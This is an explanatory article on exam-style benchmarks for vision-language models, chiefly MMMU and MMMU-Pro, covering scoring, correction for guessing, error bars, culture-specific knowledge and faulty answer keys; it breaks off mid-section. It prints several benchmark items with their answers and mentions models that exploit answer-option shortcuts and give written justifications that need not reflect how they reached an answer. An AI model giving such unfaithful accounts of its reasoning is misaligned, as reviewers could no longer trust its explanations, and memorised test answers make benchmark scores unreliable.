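# Testing vision-language models on expert and culture-specific exam questions

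## What these tests ask and how they are scored

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Papers also call these models multimodal language models, MLLMs or LMMs. Researchers often test them on exam questions, since exams exist for almost every profession and usually come with official answers. An exam-style benchmark is a fixed set of such questions that every model is given. Each question, or item, has a text, one or more images, usually a list of answer options, and an answer key, which is the answer counted as correct. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the key.

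*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for most later tests. Its college-level questions cover many subjects, and each comes with a diagram, table or other picture. The *MMMU* documentation page for EvalScope, software that runs benchmarks, shows one question as a model receives it. The prompt starts with an instruction to think step by step and end with a line giving the letter of the chosen option. A picture of a table follows, and then the question. The table lists a company's average variable costs per unit when it makes 25,000 units, and these figures appear only in the picture. The model has to find the manufacturing overhead per unit at 30,000 units. The options are $6, $7, $8 and $9, and the correct answer is $7.

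A vision-language model has to put the image and the words into the same form. In LLaVA-1.5, one of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, an encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and another layer maps them into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and question together and writes its reply piece by piece. In this kind of design, if the encoder blurs a small digit, the later stages can't recover it.

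### Perception, knowledge and reasoning

An item can require three abilities: perception (reading the figure), knowledge (recalling facts that are not on the page) and reasoning (using both to reach the answer). In an invented example, a circuit diagram shows a 12-volt battery, a 2-ohm resistor and a 4-ohm resistor, one after the other on a single loop. The question is whether the voltage across the 4-ohm resistor is 4, 6, 8 or 12 volts.

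The model has to read the three values and identify the circuit as a single loop. It also has to use the facts that the same current flows through both resistors and that voltage is current times resistance. Dividing 12 volts by the total resistance of 6 ohms gives 2 amperes, and multiplying 2 amperes by 4 ohms gives 8 volts. A model that mistakes the loop for two parallel branches will answer 12. A model that applies the false rule that resistors in series always share the voltage equally will answer 6. The answer 4 is the voltage across the other resistor.

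*MMErroR* (2026), which tests whether models can find the mistake in a worked solution, defines four types of error. Misreading a symbol or a spatial relation is a perception error, and misusing a formula or a physical law is a knowledge error. A reasoning error is an invalid step or a missing premise. The fourth type, question comprehension, would cover a model that mistook which resistor the question meant. These types can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, a model may register a zigzag line but not know that it stands for a resistor. Yue and colleagues classify this as a lack of knowledge, although it looks like a misread figure.

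Accuracy doesn't show why a model failed, because wrong answers of 4, 6 and 12 all score the same. *Do You See Me* (2025) makes this objection to visual reasoning tests in general, and *Lost in Perception* (2026) makes it for physics and geometry. One remedy is to read the model's written solutions and classify the errors by hand. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) proposes another, which is to estimate what fraction of the failures better information about the image would fix, and what fraction stronger reasoning would fix, given the visual information that the model had kept. Both fractions apply only to the model and benchmark tested. A model may fail a visual reasoning test because it lacks something other than what the designers wanted to measure.

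### General and localised knowledge

The circuit item has the same answer in every country. Answering it requires general world knowledge, meaning knowledge that holds and is taught in much the same form everywhere.

In a second invented item, a floor plan shows a straight corridor 90 metres long, and the question is how many fire extinguishers the code requires, based on distance alone. In the United States, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, limits the distance an employee has to travel to an extinguisher for ordinary combustibles, such as paper and wood, to 75 feet (22.9 metres). Two extinguishers are enough if each is 22.5 metres from a different end of the corridor, because nobody is then more than 22.5 metres from the nearest one. In Japan the limit is 20 metres of walking distance, according to guidance from Ginowan City in Okinawa. One extinguisher then covers at most 40 metres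 of corridor, so the plan needs three.

The same drawing and arithmetic therefore lead to two different correct answers. If a model reads the plan and divides correctly but answers "two" to the Japanese question, its only failure is one of knowledge.

Real fire codes regulate more than distance. Guidance from Ginowan City gives the example of a fire-resistant school with four storeys and 800 square metres. The school needs one unit of extinguishing capacity per 200 square metres, or four units in total, and must also meet the 20-metre rule on each floor. The distance is measured along the route a person can walk, around walls and fittings, so the model still has to read the plan carefully. OSHA's *Extinguisher Placement and Spacing* gives a different rule of thumb for American offices and classrooms, one extinguisher rated 2-A for every 3,000 square feet, and neither area figure can be worked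 out from first principles.

Knowledge of this sort is localised, meaning that it belongs to one country or culture. Translating a question doesn't remove the need for it. The Japanese extinguisher question still requires knowledge of Japan when someone asks it in English. Son, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *KMMLU*, a text-only benchmark of Korean exam questions, point out that MMLU, the English-language exam benchmark that others often translate, contains questions that assume knowledge of the American legal system, and these still do after translation. A question also doesn't require localised knowledge just because it comes from a particular country's exam, since many engineering questions in Korean exams require only knowledge of engineering.

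Localised knowledge can be divided into two kinds. Heritage knowledge concerns a country's art, history, buildings and customs. Institutional knowledge concerns its laws, technical standards, and official categories and terms, and the extinguisher item tests this kind. *JMMMU* (Onohara, Miyai and colleagues, 2024), a Japanese counterpart to MMMU, divides its subjects into culture-agnostic ones and culture-specific ones, which depend on localised knowledge. Most of the culture-specific material concerns heritage, including woodblock prints, noh theatre, temples, shrines and Japanese history.

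The Korean examples that Son and colleagues print include both sorts. One question is about brewing traditional rice wines, and another asks for the minimum distance that regulations require between the outer wall of an apartment building and the edge of a road. The brewing question has a fairly stable answer that people write about in several languages, while the required distance can change when the government amends the regulation, and hardly anyone outside Korea has a reason to discuss it. A model might well do well on one sort and badly on the other, so a good score on questions about temples is weak evidence that it knows building law. Some items don't fit clearly into either sort. The culture-specific part of the Japanese test also includes world history as Japanese textbooks teach it, and one Korean question, which combines geography and physics, asks how a long spell of southwest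 wind affects the country's east coast.

### From a reply to a score

Most items are multiple choice, typically with four options. For the rest, the model must supply a number, a word or a short phrase. Multiple choice is popular because it is easy to mark, while open answers can be hard to judge even for people, as *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) notes. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025), a later version of the Japanese test, turned its 50 open questions into multiple choice to make the scores easier to interpret. However, the options can help a model reach the right answer despite a mistake. A model that gets the circuit calculation wrong and arrives at 7.6 volts can still choose the correct answer, 8, from the list.

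Models often reply with several paragraphs instead of a single letter, so a program has to find the answer in the text. The older method uses rules that search the reply for patterns such as "the answer is B". If Yue and colleagues' rules find no valid answer, their program picks an option at random for a multiple-choice item and marks an open item wrong. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how much prompts affect scores, tries rules first, passes unclear replies to a second model, and marks any that are still unresolved as wrong. If one reply in five has no recognisable answer and each question has four options, random picks add about 5 points to the model's accuracy, while marking those replies wrong adds none.

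How often rules fail depends on the test. For the Persian exam benchmark *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), the rules found no match in about half of the replies, and a second model read those. The second model also recorded when the tested model replied that the image was missing. This is useful in an image-withheld test, where researchers give a model the question without its picture to see how well it can answer from the text alone.

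A second model is more flexible than a list of patterns, and for open answers it can recognise that "8 V" and "eight volts" are the same. But it can make mistakes that rules cannot, such as answering the exam question itself. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) found that ChatGPT sometimes did this when asked to extract answers. It extracted correctly 66.4% of the time, against 95% for a script of rules, though this was an early attempt with an early model. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, compared both methods with 1,200 human judgements before relying on a second model. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) found that the scorer for *KMMMU*, a test built from Korean exam questions that models had failed, mostly agreed with human labels on 600 outputs.

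The instruction to the model also matters. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a harder version of MMMU, uses two prompts. The direct prompt reads "Answer directly with the option letter from the given choices." The other is an instruction to think step by step, writing out the reasoning (called a chain of thought), and to put the letter on the last line. For the Japanese test, Onohara and colleagues ask for direct answers. For the Korean test, Lee and colleagues allow reasoning in any language and ask for the final answer in a marked box. Scores on the two tests therefore differ in prompt as well as in questions.

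Writing out the steps helps with calculations like the circuit item, where each result feeds the next, but it may make a model worse at reading images. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) checked at several points in a model's reasoning whether it could still judge claims about the picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, the scores fell as the reasoning went on and ended near chance. Written reasoning can also mislead people who use it to diagnose errors. According to *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), a model may pick the right option and then justify it in a way that does not reflect how it got there. Error counts based on written reasoning are therefore useful, but less reliable than accuracy figures.

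### Guessing and sampling error

A model that knows nothing still scores about 25% with four options and 10% with ten. This is the chance level. To see what it does to a score, suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy p is then k + (1 − k)c, where c is the chance level, and solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

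After correcting for guessing, an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%, on a test with four options and (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 33%, on a test with ten. Raw scores from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable. The chance level also needs checking, because some items may have fewer options than others. In the ten-option version of *MMMU-Pro*, such items raise the chance level from 10% to 12.8%, which lowers the corrected score to about 31%.

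The correction formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which is rarely exactly true. A model that can rule out two of four options has an even chance of picking the right one of the remaining two, so the formula counts some answers as known when the model only narrowed them down. The corrected figure is therefore approximate. Papers on these tests generally report raw accuracy alongside the score expected from random guessing.

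The other source of doubt is the limited number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and asks how far the score would move with another draw. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of items. For an accuracy of 30% on 300 items this is √(0.3 × 0.7/300), or about 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, about 5 points, so the result is compatible with anything from roughly 25% to 35%. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

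If a second model scores 36% on the same 300 items and the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the 6-point gap is about 7.5 points, so the gap could easily be noise. But both models answered the same questions, and models tend to get the same questions wrong. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference on each item. If the two sets of marks have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 5.3 points, slightly less than the gap. Many papers print only the totals, so readers can't do this calculation. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, warns that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand items.

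The simple formula assumes that questions are independent, but several questions about one figure are not. In a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the formula for fewer than a few hundred items, so 300 is near the minimum. Some papers instead report the spread over repeated runs on the same items, which measures how consistent a model's answers are but not how much its score depends on which items the benchmark contains. Neither kind of error bar accounts for mistakes in the answer key.

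Two further problems, contamination and saturation, arise as a benchmark ages. Contamination is the presence of test items or their sources in a model's training data, which lets the model recall answers it should have to work out. Yue and colleagues told their question collectors to prefer items whose answers were printed separately from the questions, such as at the back of the textbook. This lowers the risk but does not remove it. Saturation occurs when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

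## MMMU: college exam questions with images

By 2023, vision-language models were scoring close to the maximum on several common tests. CogVLM, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), had reached 85% on VQA-v2, a set of everyday questions about pictures, and 92% on the picture questions in ScienceQA, most of which are at elementary or middle-school level. Harder exam benchmarks such as MMLU contained only text. Yue and colleagues built MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) to combine college-level difficulty with images. Their long-term interest was "Expert AGI", a proposed level at which an AI system matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. College exams seemed a natural starting point because universities design them to test adults who have specialised in a subject.

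### Building the test

Yue and colleagues began with a list of common university majors and kept those in which images carry useful information. They left out law and linguistics because they couldn't find enough suitable questions with pictures. More than 50 university students, including some of the authors, collected questions in their own subjects from textbooks and websites, and wrote new ones where necessary.

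The initial MMMU collection had about 13,000 questions. The authors looked for duplicates by comparing wording and source URLs, corrected formatting and typing errors, and rated each question's difficulty. They dropped the roughly 10% rated very easy. The paper's main text doesn't mention a second person solving each question to check its answer, so these checks could miss a wrong answer copied from a source.

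MMMU has 11,550 questions in 30 subjects and 183 subfields, grouped into six disciplines. About 94% are multiple choice. The development set has 150 questions, five per subject, which researchers can put in a prompt as worked examples. The validation set has 900 questions, 30 per subject, for trying out models and prompts. The remaining 10,500 questions form the test set, which has more questions in some subjects than others. The technology and engineering discipline has 2,784 test questions, compared with 947 for humanities and social science, so it counts almost three times as much towards the overall score.

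The images in MMMU fall into about 30 types. Yue, Ni and colleagues' project page, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*, lists 3,184 diagrams and 2,267 tables, but only 770 photographs, 573 chemical structures, 335 pieces of sheet music and 170 maps.

### Four items worked through

One economics question is to find the equilibrium interest rate from a graph of the supply and demand curves for credit card borrowing. This requires knowing only that equilibrium is where the curves cross, and then reading the interest rate at that point, which is 8%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, stated the rule correctly but read the rate as 9%.

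An accounting item requires more steps. The picture is a trial balance, a table with the balance of every account in a company's books, and the question is what retained earnings, the profits it has kept, the company should report. The solver has to know which rows count as expenses and that closing retained earnings equal the opening figure plus net income minus dividends. The table gives revenue of $74,000 and expenses of $52,400, so net income is $21,600. Adding the opening $4,200 and subtracting $8,000 in dividends gives $17,800. GPT-4V used the right method but took $6,000 as the opening figure, which is the balance for salaries payable, two rows higher. The model therefore arrived at $19,600 and reported that no option matched.

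In one music question, the picture shows the notes G and E flat on a staff, and the solver has to name the interval. The notes are eight semitones apart, which makes a minor sixth. GPT-4V misread them as F and D, which are nine semitones apart, and answered "major 6th", the correct name for that interval.

The last example shows a chemical structure and asks whether carbon 2 and carbon 3 are each labelled R or S. These labels distinguish the two mirror-image arrangements possible when a carbon atom is attached to four different groups. The solver has to see which groups are attached and how they are arranged in space, and know the rules that rank them, mainly by atomic number. With the lowest-ranked group pointing away from the viewer, the other three run clockwise (R) or anticlockwise (S) from highest to lowest rank. GPT-4V answered 2R, 3S, which matches the key, but its reasoning is wrong.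 It describes one neighbour of carbon 2 as an ethyl group, which contains only carbon and hydrogen. That neighbour is carbon 3, which the same reply later describes as having a chlorine atom attached. Yue and colleagues list the reply among the correct cases.

### First scores of models and students

GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the test set, where random guessing scored 23.9%. Corrected for guessing, its score is about 42%. The best open-weight models when the paper was submitted, such as BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, scored about 34%, the same as GPT-4 given only the text of the questions.

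Yue and colleagues also gave text-only models either the output of OCR software, which reads the text in an image, or a written description of the picture. Overall scores rose by less than two points, and they concluded that the questions require a deeper joint reading of text and image. This is weak evidence, because the descriptions came from LLaVA-1.5, which could answer only a third of the questions and may well have left out details needed to answer them.

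For a human comparison, 90 final-year college students, three per subject, each answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject. They could use textbooks but not the internet. The paper reports a worst score of 76.2%, a middle score of 82.6% and a best of 88.6%. The table compares the middle score with GPT-4V's accuracy, in percent.

| Discipline | GPT-4V, test set | GPT-4V, validation set | Students' middle score, validation set |
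|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social science | 76.3 | 72.5 | 85.0 |
| Art and design | 65.3 | 65.8 | 84.2 |
| Business | 64.3 | 59.3 | 86.0 |
| Health and medicine | 63.5 | 64.7 | 78.8 |
| Science | 48.4 | 54.7 | 84.7 |
| Technology and engineering | 41.7 | 36.7 | 79.1 |
| All | 55.7 | 56.8 | 82.6 |

The students' middle scores differ by only about 7 points between disciplines, while GPT-4V's validation scores differ by almost 36. The engineering questions were therefore not much harder than the others, at least for people who study engineering. Yue and colleagues attribute the model's pattern to art and humanities questions, which tend to have more natural images and require less reasoning. The results by image type fit this explanation. The open-weight models did relatively well on photographs and paintings, which are common in training data, while all the models did badly on geometric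 shapes, sheet music and chemical structures, in some cases hardly better than guessing. But images can't fully explain the humanities scores, since GPT-4 scored 82.1% on the literature questions without seeing any.

Raw scores for single subjects can mislead because guessing earns more in some subjects than in others. GPT-4V scored 38.6% in music and 27.0% in electronics, but random choice scored 31.7% in music and only 10.5% in electronics, presumably because many electronics questions are open-ended. After correction for guessing, GPT-4V scored about 10% in music and 18% in electronics.

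The best human score of 88.6%, often treated as the level of a top expert, combines the results of students from different subjects, because nobody answered all 900 questions. Much of the gap between the worst and best scores could be luck. On 30 questions, the score of a student whose true accuracy is 82.6% has a standard error of about 7 points. If the authors picked the best of three equally able students in each subject, the pooled best score would be up to 6 points above the average, or about 88.5%, and the worst would be about as far below it. The real effect would be somewhat smaller, since the three students answered the same questions. The middle score is the safest of the three to use, and it describes final-year students working in their own subject with a textbook at hand.

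### What GPT-4V got wrong

Yue and colleagues sampled 150 of GPT-4V's errors at random, and people who knew the subjects looked for the root cause of each. They attributed 35% to faulty perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. Most of the rest came from misreading the question (6%) or refusing to answer (3%).

GPT-4V's mistakes on the trial balance and the interest rate are perception errors. The paper's example of missing knowledge is a diagram of a finite automaton, a simple abstract machine in computer science. GPT-4V saw the double circles but didn't know that they mark an accept state, in which the machine accepts its input. In a calculus question that illustrates faulty reasoning, a paper cone has to hold 36π cubic inches of water, and the task is to find the radius and height that need the least paper. GPT-4V set up the right equations, judged the differentiation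 too complex and tested the volumes of the four options instead. It got two of the volumes wrong and rejected a cone with radius 3√3 and height 4, which does hold 36π cubic inches.

With 150 cases, the order of the three causes is uncertain. Perception leads reasoning by 9 points, but the margin of error on that gap is about 12 points. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one chemistry item, GPT-4V had to find the point on a phase diagram where a solid and its vapour are in equilibrium. It correctly wrote that such a point lies on the line between the solid and gas regions, but then picked a point off that line. The annotators called this a lack of knowledge, though it looks more like a misread diagram.

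The mix of errors may have changed since. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) audited 18 vision-language benchmarks, including MMMU, and classified the errors that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made on the items the audit kept. Reasoning failures made up 41.5%, perception errors 22.8% and knowledge gaps 17.9%. One would expect this if models had learned to read figures better. However, the items come from many tests besides MMMU, and the audit had already removed the easy ones, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

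### College level and expert level

The questions are less advanced than the word "expert" in the paper's title suggests, and some are not clearly at college level. In one geometry item, two parallel chords cut off arcs of 104 and 168 degrees, and the task is to find one of the two equal arcs between them. The answer is (360 − 104 − 168)/2, or 44 degrees, which takes only school mathematics. Other questions are much harder. The authors rated about a quarter of the test set as hard, and GPT-4V scored 31.2% on those.

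Even a hard exam question leaves out much of the work that an expert, such as a doctor or an engineer, has to do alone. The question's writer has already defined the problem, selected the relevant data and, in most cases, listed the right answer among the options.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that MMMU is not a sufficient test for Expert AGI, because no direct mapping exists between an MMMU score and the 90th percentile of skilled adults. They argue that a strong score should still be necessary. That seems reasonable for a system that is supposed to have expertise in every field, though no human expert would pass such a test, and each student in the comparison answered questions in only one subject. A necessary condition is mainly useful while models fail it, because once they pass, the score no longer shows how far they are from expert work.

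### Whose curriculum

Several of the printed examples have an American setting. One shows fossils in rock layers in New York State, and another is about the dining room of Frank Lloyd Wright's Robie House in Chicago. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Yue and colleagues also print a probability question based on a graph from Gallup, the American polling company.

Even so, these questions mostly require general knowledge. Lower rock layers are normally older than the ones above them in any country, and the Gallup question is about probability. Even the Robie House question, about what makes the table feel like a room within a room, can be partly answered from the photograph, which shows tall chair backs and lamps at the corners of the table.

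Art and history are more exposed to the problem. One question is about where Velázquez's *Las Meninas* originally hung (in the king's study), and others concern the patron of Hagia Sophia and the columns of the mosque-cathedral in Córdoba. These questions test heritage knowledge, and their selection resembles that of an English-language survey course. It includes Islamic architecture as well as Western art, but a Japanese or Korean course would probably choose other buildings. A geography question shows circled areas on a map of the Middle East. The correct answer is that they produce oil, and the wrong options include control by al-Qaeda and by the "U.S.-led military coalition as of 2003". The correct answer is general knowledge, but the wrong options reflect what an American class was likely to have discussed.

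A few printed examples can't show how common this is. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that manual selection may carry biases, but their summary statistics cover things like image position and question length, not countries. Onohara and colleagues, who built the Japanese counterpart, judged six of the 30 subjects to be culture-dependent, which suggests that the problem is real but limited to a minority of subjects. MMMU also omits law, the subject with the most institutional knowledge, so a high score is little evidence that a model knows any country's rules, including those of the United States.

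### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

Yue and colleagues attributed 2% of the 150 sampled errors, about three cases, to annotation mistakes. Scaled up to all of GPT-4V's errors, that is roughly 1% of the test set. But this estimate leaves out the faulty items on which GPT-4V was marked correct.

In one marketing item, a golf instructor records four students' scores before and after her class, and the task is to choose the right statistical test. The answer key gives "a test of two independent means", which GPT-4V chose. However, the two sets of scores are not independent because they come from the same four players. The standard method is a paired test, which uses each player's change in score, but no option names it. The question matches an exercise in OpenStax's *Bringing It Together*, a page of problems from a free online textbook. A neighbouring exercise on that page offers "matched or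 paired samples" as an option. Because the page is public, the question could easily have been in a model's training data.

Another item scored as correct is garbled. The question is about the most likely diagnosis for a newborn, but the picture and the options are about eyesight and corrective lenses. GPT-4V picked the true statement about short-sightedness, which does not answer the question.

The answer key for one biology question appears to be wrong. The picture shows the ABC model of flower development, in which three classes of genes determine what grows in each ring of the flower. Class A alone produces sepals, A with B produces petals, B with C produces stamens, and C alone produces carpels. The question is what happens if a B gene is attached to the switch of an A gene. B is then active wherever A is, so both outer rings should become petals, and the flower should have carpels,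 stamens, petals and petals from the inside out. GPT-4V worked this out, found no such option and chose the closest one. The key has sepals in both outer rings, which contradicts the model in the picture, but the annotators recorded a reasoning error by GPT-4V.

In three more examples in the paper's appendix, GPT-4V's answer matches the printed key but is listed as an error. For the phase diagram, the printed key is point 3, while the explanation below it gives point 8 as correct. These may be misprints in the appendix rather than mistakes in the dataset. The examples were also chosen by hand, so they can't be used to estimate how many keys are wrong.

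Yuan and colleagues ran a larger check, starting with 23,250 items from their 18 benchmarks. They first removed the items that models could often solve without the image and those that nearly all models solved with it, which left 8,831. They then used simple rules to flag 5,477 of these as suspicious, for example because most models agreed on an answer other than the key. Five models reviewed the flagged items in two rounds, and human experts checked every item that at least three of the models marked as faulty. The experts confirmed that 1,569 items had a wrong key, an ambiguous question or an answer that a program can't score reliably.

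That is 18% of the 8,831 items. The rate for complete benchmarks is probably lower, since the earlier filters had removed most of the easy items, and faults are more likely among items that models get wrong. Of the 695 items that all 12 models in one trial failed, 27.8% were defective. Yuan and colleagues don't give a separate figure for MMMU. They warn that the reviewing models may miss the same faults and that another group of experts could decide some cases differently. *JMMMU-Pro* corrected a mistake in an agriculture question that the Japanese test had translated from MMMU.

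Wrong answers in the key account for a larger share of a model's errors as models improve. If 1% of the key's answers are wrong and a model loses a point on each, they account for about 2% of GPT-4V's errors, but 7% of the errors of a model with 86% accuracy.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores rose quickly after the first results. In 2024, OpenAI reported 69.1% on the validation set for GPT-4o, GPT-4V's successor. AI Stats, a site that collects the scores laboratories publish for their own models, lists 84.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 85.4% for GPT-5.1 in November. For 2026, it lists 85.4% for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro in February and 86% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus in April, the highest score on the site.

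All of these scores are above the students' middle score of 82.6%, but they are too close together to rank the models. Laboratories usually report results on the 900 validation questions, where a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points. GPT-5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus differ by 1.8 points, and the two laboratories may have used different prompts and settings.

Independent testing shows a similar pattern on MMMU-Pro, the harder successor. For its *MMMU Pro* leaderboard, Vals AI (2026) tested models on about 1,700 of the benchmark's questions, with four options each. By September 2026 the top ten models were within 2.5 points of each other, led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 90.6%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are saturated. It also concludes that the leading models have slightly surpassed the best human experts, but the 88.6% human score it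 uses for comparison comes from students who answered a different set of questions, the original MMMU validation set.

Part of MMMU still separates strong models. Yuan and colleagues kept only 15.7% of its questions after removing those that were faulty, that nearly all models solved, or that models could often answer from the text alone. On the remaining questions from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.2%, Qwen 3.6 Plus 64.4%, GPT-5 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.9%. These scores are low partly because the audit removed the questions that nearly all models solved. The gaps between the models are more informative, and are much wider than in the published MMMU scores.

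## MMMU-Pro: the same questions with shortcuts removed

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU in 2024, but it wasn't clear how much of that score depended on the pictures. Yue and colleagues found that models with no image input could answer some of the questions. In September 2024 they released MMMU-Pro, which reuses MMMU's questions but drops many that models can answer from the text alone, adds more wrong options, and presents every question in a second format.

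### Two flaws in MMMU

Some MMMU questions hardly depend on their pictures. One shows a cartoon, and the question is which group most strongly supported "the Grange, represented by the standing figure in the cartoon". The options are Western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, identified the Grange as an American farmers' organisation and correctly chose Western farmers. The cartoon would matter only if the question didn't name the Grange and the solver had to identify it from the figure.

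For other questions, a person would need the picture, but a model can infer the answer from the options. One biology question asks which of five stages each letter marks in a figure of a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) attacking a cell. Letters on such figures usually follow the order of events, and only one option lists the stages in a possible order: attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation and lysis (when the cell bursts). Another option has the virus entering the cell before attaching to it. Llama-3-70B replied that it could not see the image but still picked the right option.

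Both answers show knowledge of history or biology, but they are not evidence that a model can read a cartoon or a diagram. A vision-language model given the same questions could take the same shortcuts.

### Filtering the questions

Yue and colleagues removed such items by model-based filtering, which drops questions that selected models answer correctly. They gave four open-weight text-only models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8x22B) the questions with the images removed. Each model tried each question ten times and had to answer even if it replied that it needed the image. A question counted as answerable by a model if the model got it right more than five times. Yue and colleagues then dropped every question that was answerable by at least three of the four models.

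Asking each model ten times partly protects against lucky guesses. A model that guesses independently among four options each time has about a 2% chance of being right six times or more, and three models would almost never do so on the same question. But models tend to repeat their answers. If each of the four models picked an arbitrary option and always repeated it, at least three would be right on about 5% of the questions. The filter may therefore have removed some questions that do need their pictures, but this did little harm because MMMU has thousands more.

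The questions the filter left in are a bigger problem. A question stays even if two of the four models answer it correctly from the text every time, or if all four are right in exactly half of their attempts. The filter also reflects what these models could do in 2024. Stronger models know more and can work out more from the options. In 2026, researchers found that models still do well on MMMU-Pro without the images. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the test may still contain statistical shortcuts.

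The researchers drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 in each of the 30 subjects, so the subjects count almost equally. Technology and engineering still has about 1.75 times as many questions as humanities and social science, because it has seven subjects rather than four, but the split is more even than in MMMU's test set.

### Ten options and a single picture

The next step was to raise the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 screened out those that were irrelevant or illogical. A human reviewer then checked each question's options and fixed or replaced bad ones, and two more experts checked the result. The reviewers also rechecked the questions and removed 70 that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

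Using GPT-4o and Claude to write a test on which both are later scored could raise their scores, or lower them if the wrong answers were ones they were likely to choose. The results show no large effect. GPT-4o lost 10.7 points when the number of options rose from four to ten, about the same as Qwen2-VL-72B (10.1) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (11.2). Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 8.7, the least of any model tested, but the difference is too small to show that the screening helped it.

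Finally, annotators made a vision-only version of all 1,730 questions. They displayed each question on a simulated screen and took a screenshot or photograph of it, varying the background, font and text size. The model receives only this picture, which contains the question, the options and the figure. Yue and colleagues argue that people often send AI systems a screenshot instead of typing out a question. The Japanese test JMMMU-Pro later used the same format.

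A model's MMMU-Pro score is the average of its accuracy in the ten-option and vision-only settings. For comparison, the paper also tests models on the 1,730 questions with their original options, usually four.

### What lowered the scores in 2024

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 2024 models, with the figure corrected for guessing in parentheses.

| Model | Four options | Ten options | Vision-only |
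|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7 (53.0) | 54.0 (47.2) | 49.7 (42.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 (51.7) | 55.0 (48.4) | 48.0 (40.6) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.6 (47.5) | 49.4 (42.0) | 44.4 (36.5) |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3 (40.5) | 39.9 (31.1) | 35.2 (26.0) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 52.3 (36.5) | 38.0 (28.9) | 24.0 (13.2) |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 46.8 (29.2) | 35.9 (26.5) | 14.1 (1.9) |
| Random choice | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |

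Much of the fall between the first two columns is a matter of arithmetic. GPT-4o's 64.7% with four options is the score of a model that knows 53.0% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. With ten options, where the chance level is 12.8%, the same model would score

0.530 + 0.470 × 0.128 = 0.590

or 59.0%. Lost guessing therefore explains about 5.7 of the 10.7 points, and the other 5 need a different explanation.

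Partial knowledge is the most likely explanation, since ruling out a couple of wrong options helps much less when there are ten. Yue and colleagues also found that models often pick the option closest to their own result. In the circuit example, the model calculated 7.6 volts and got the right answer only because 8 was the closest option. If a longer list included 7.5, the model would choose that and rightly be marked wrong. A few of the new options may also be defensible answers, though three human checks should have made this rare.

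Weaker models guess more often, so they lost more points when guesses became less likely to be right. Fewer lucky guesses explain about 7 of the 15.4 points that GPT-4o mini lost, and almost 9 of the 10.9 that VILA-1.5-40B lost. The rest of the drop was about 8 points for GPT-4o mini but only about 2 for VILA-1.5-40B, so it was not always larger for weaker models.

Removing questions seems to have lowered GPT-4o's score by itself. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation set and 64.7% on the MMMU-Pro questions with four options. For the students who took the original MMMU test, the middle score was almost the same on all 900 validation questions (82.6%) as on the 577 that MMMU-Pro kept (82.1%). The filter therefore seems to have removed questions that were easier than average for GPT-4o but not for people, as one would expect if models had been using shortcuts. The comparison is loose for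 GPT-4o because about two thirds of the MMMU-Pro questions come from outside the validation set.

GPT-4o's overall MMMU-Pro score is 51.9%, about 17 points below its MMMU score. The change of questions accounts for about 4 of these points, the extra options for about 11, and the vision-only format for about 2, since that format counts for only half of the overall score. Across all the models, the gap between the two benchmarks ranged from 16.8 to 26.9 points. Yue and colleagues interpret these large gaps as a sign that models have limited multimodal understanding, but about a third of GPT-4o's gap arises only because guesses are less likely to be right when there are more options.

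### Reading the text and answering the question

The vision-only setting adds a task, because the model has to read the question from the picture. To check whether this was the difficulty, Yue and colleagues asked the models to copy out the question and options without solving anything. They compared each copy with the original using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

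OCR accuracy = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

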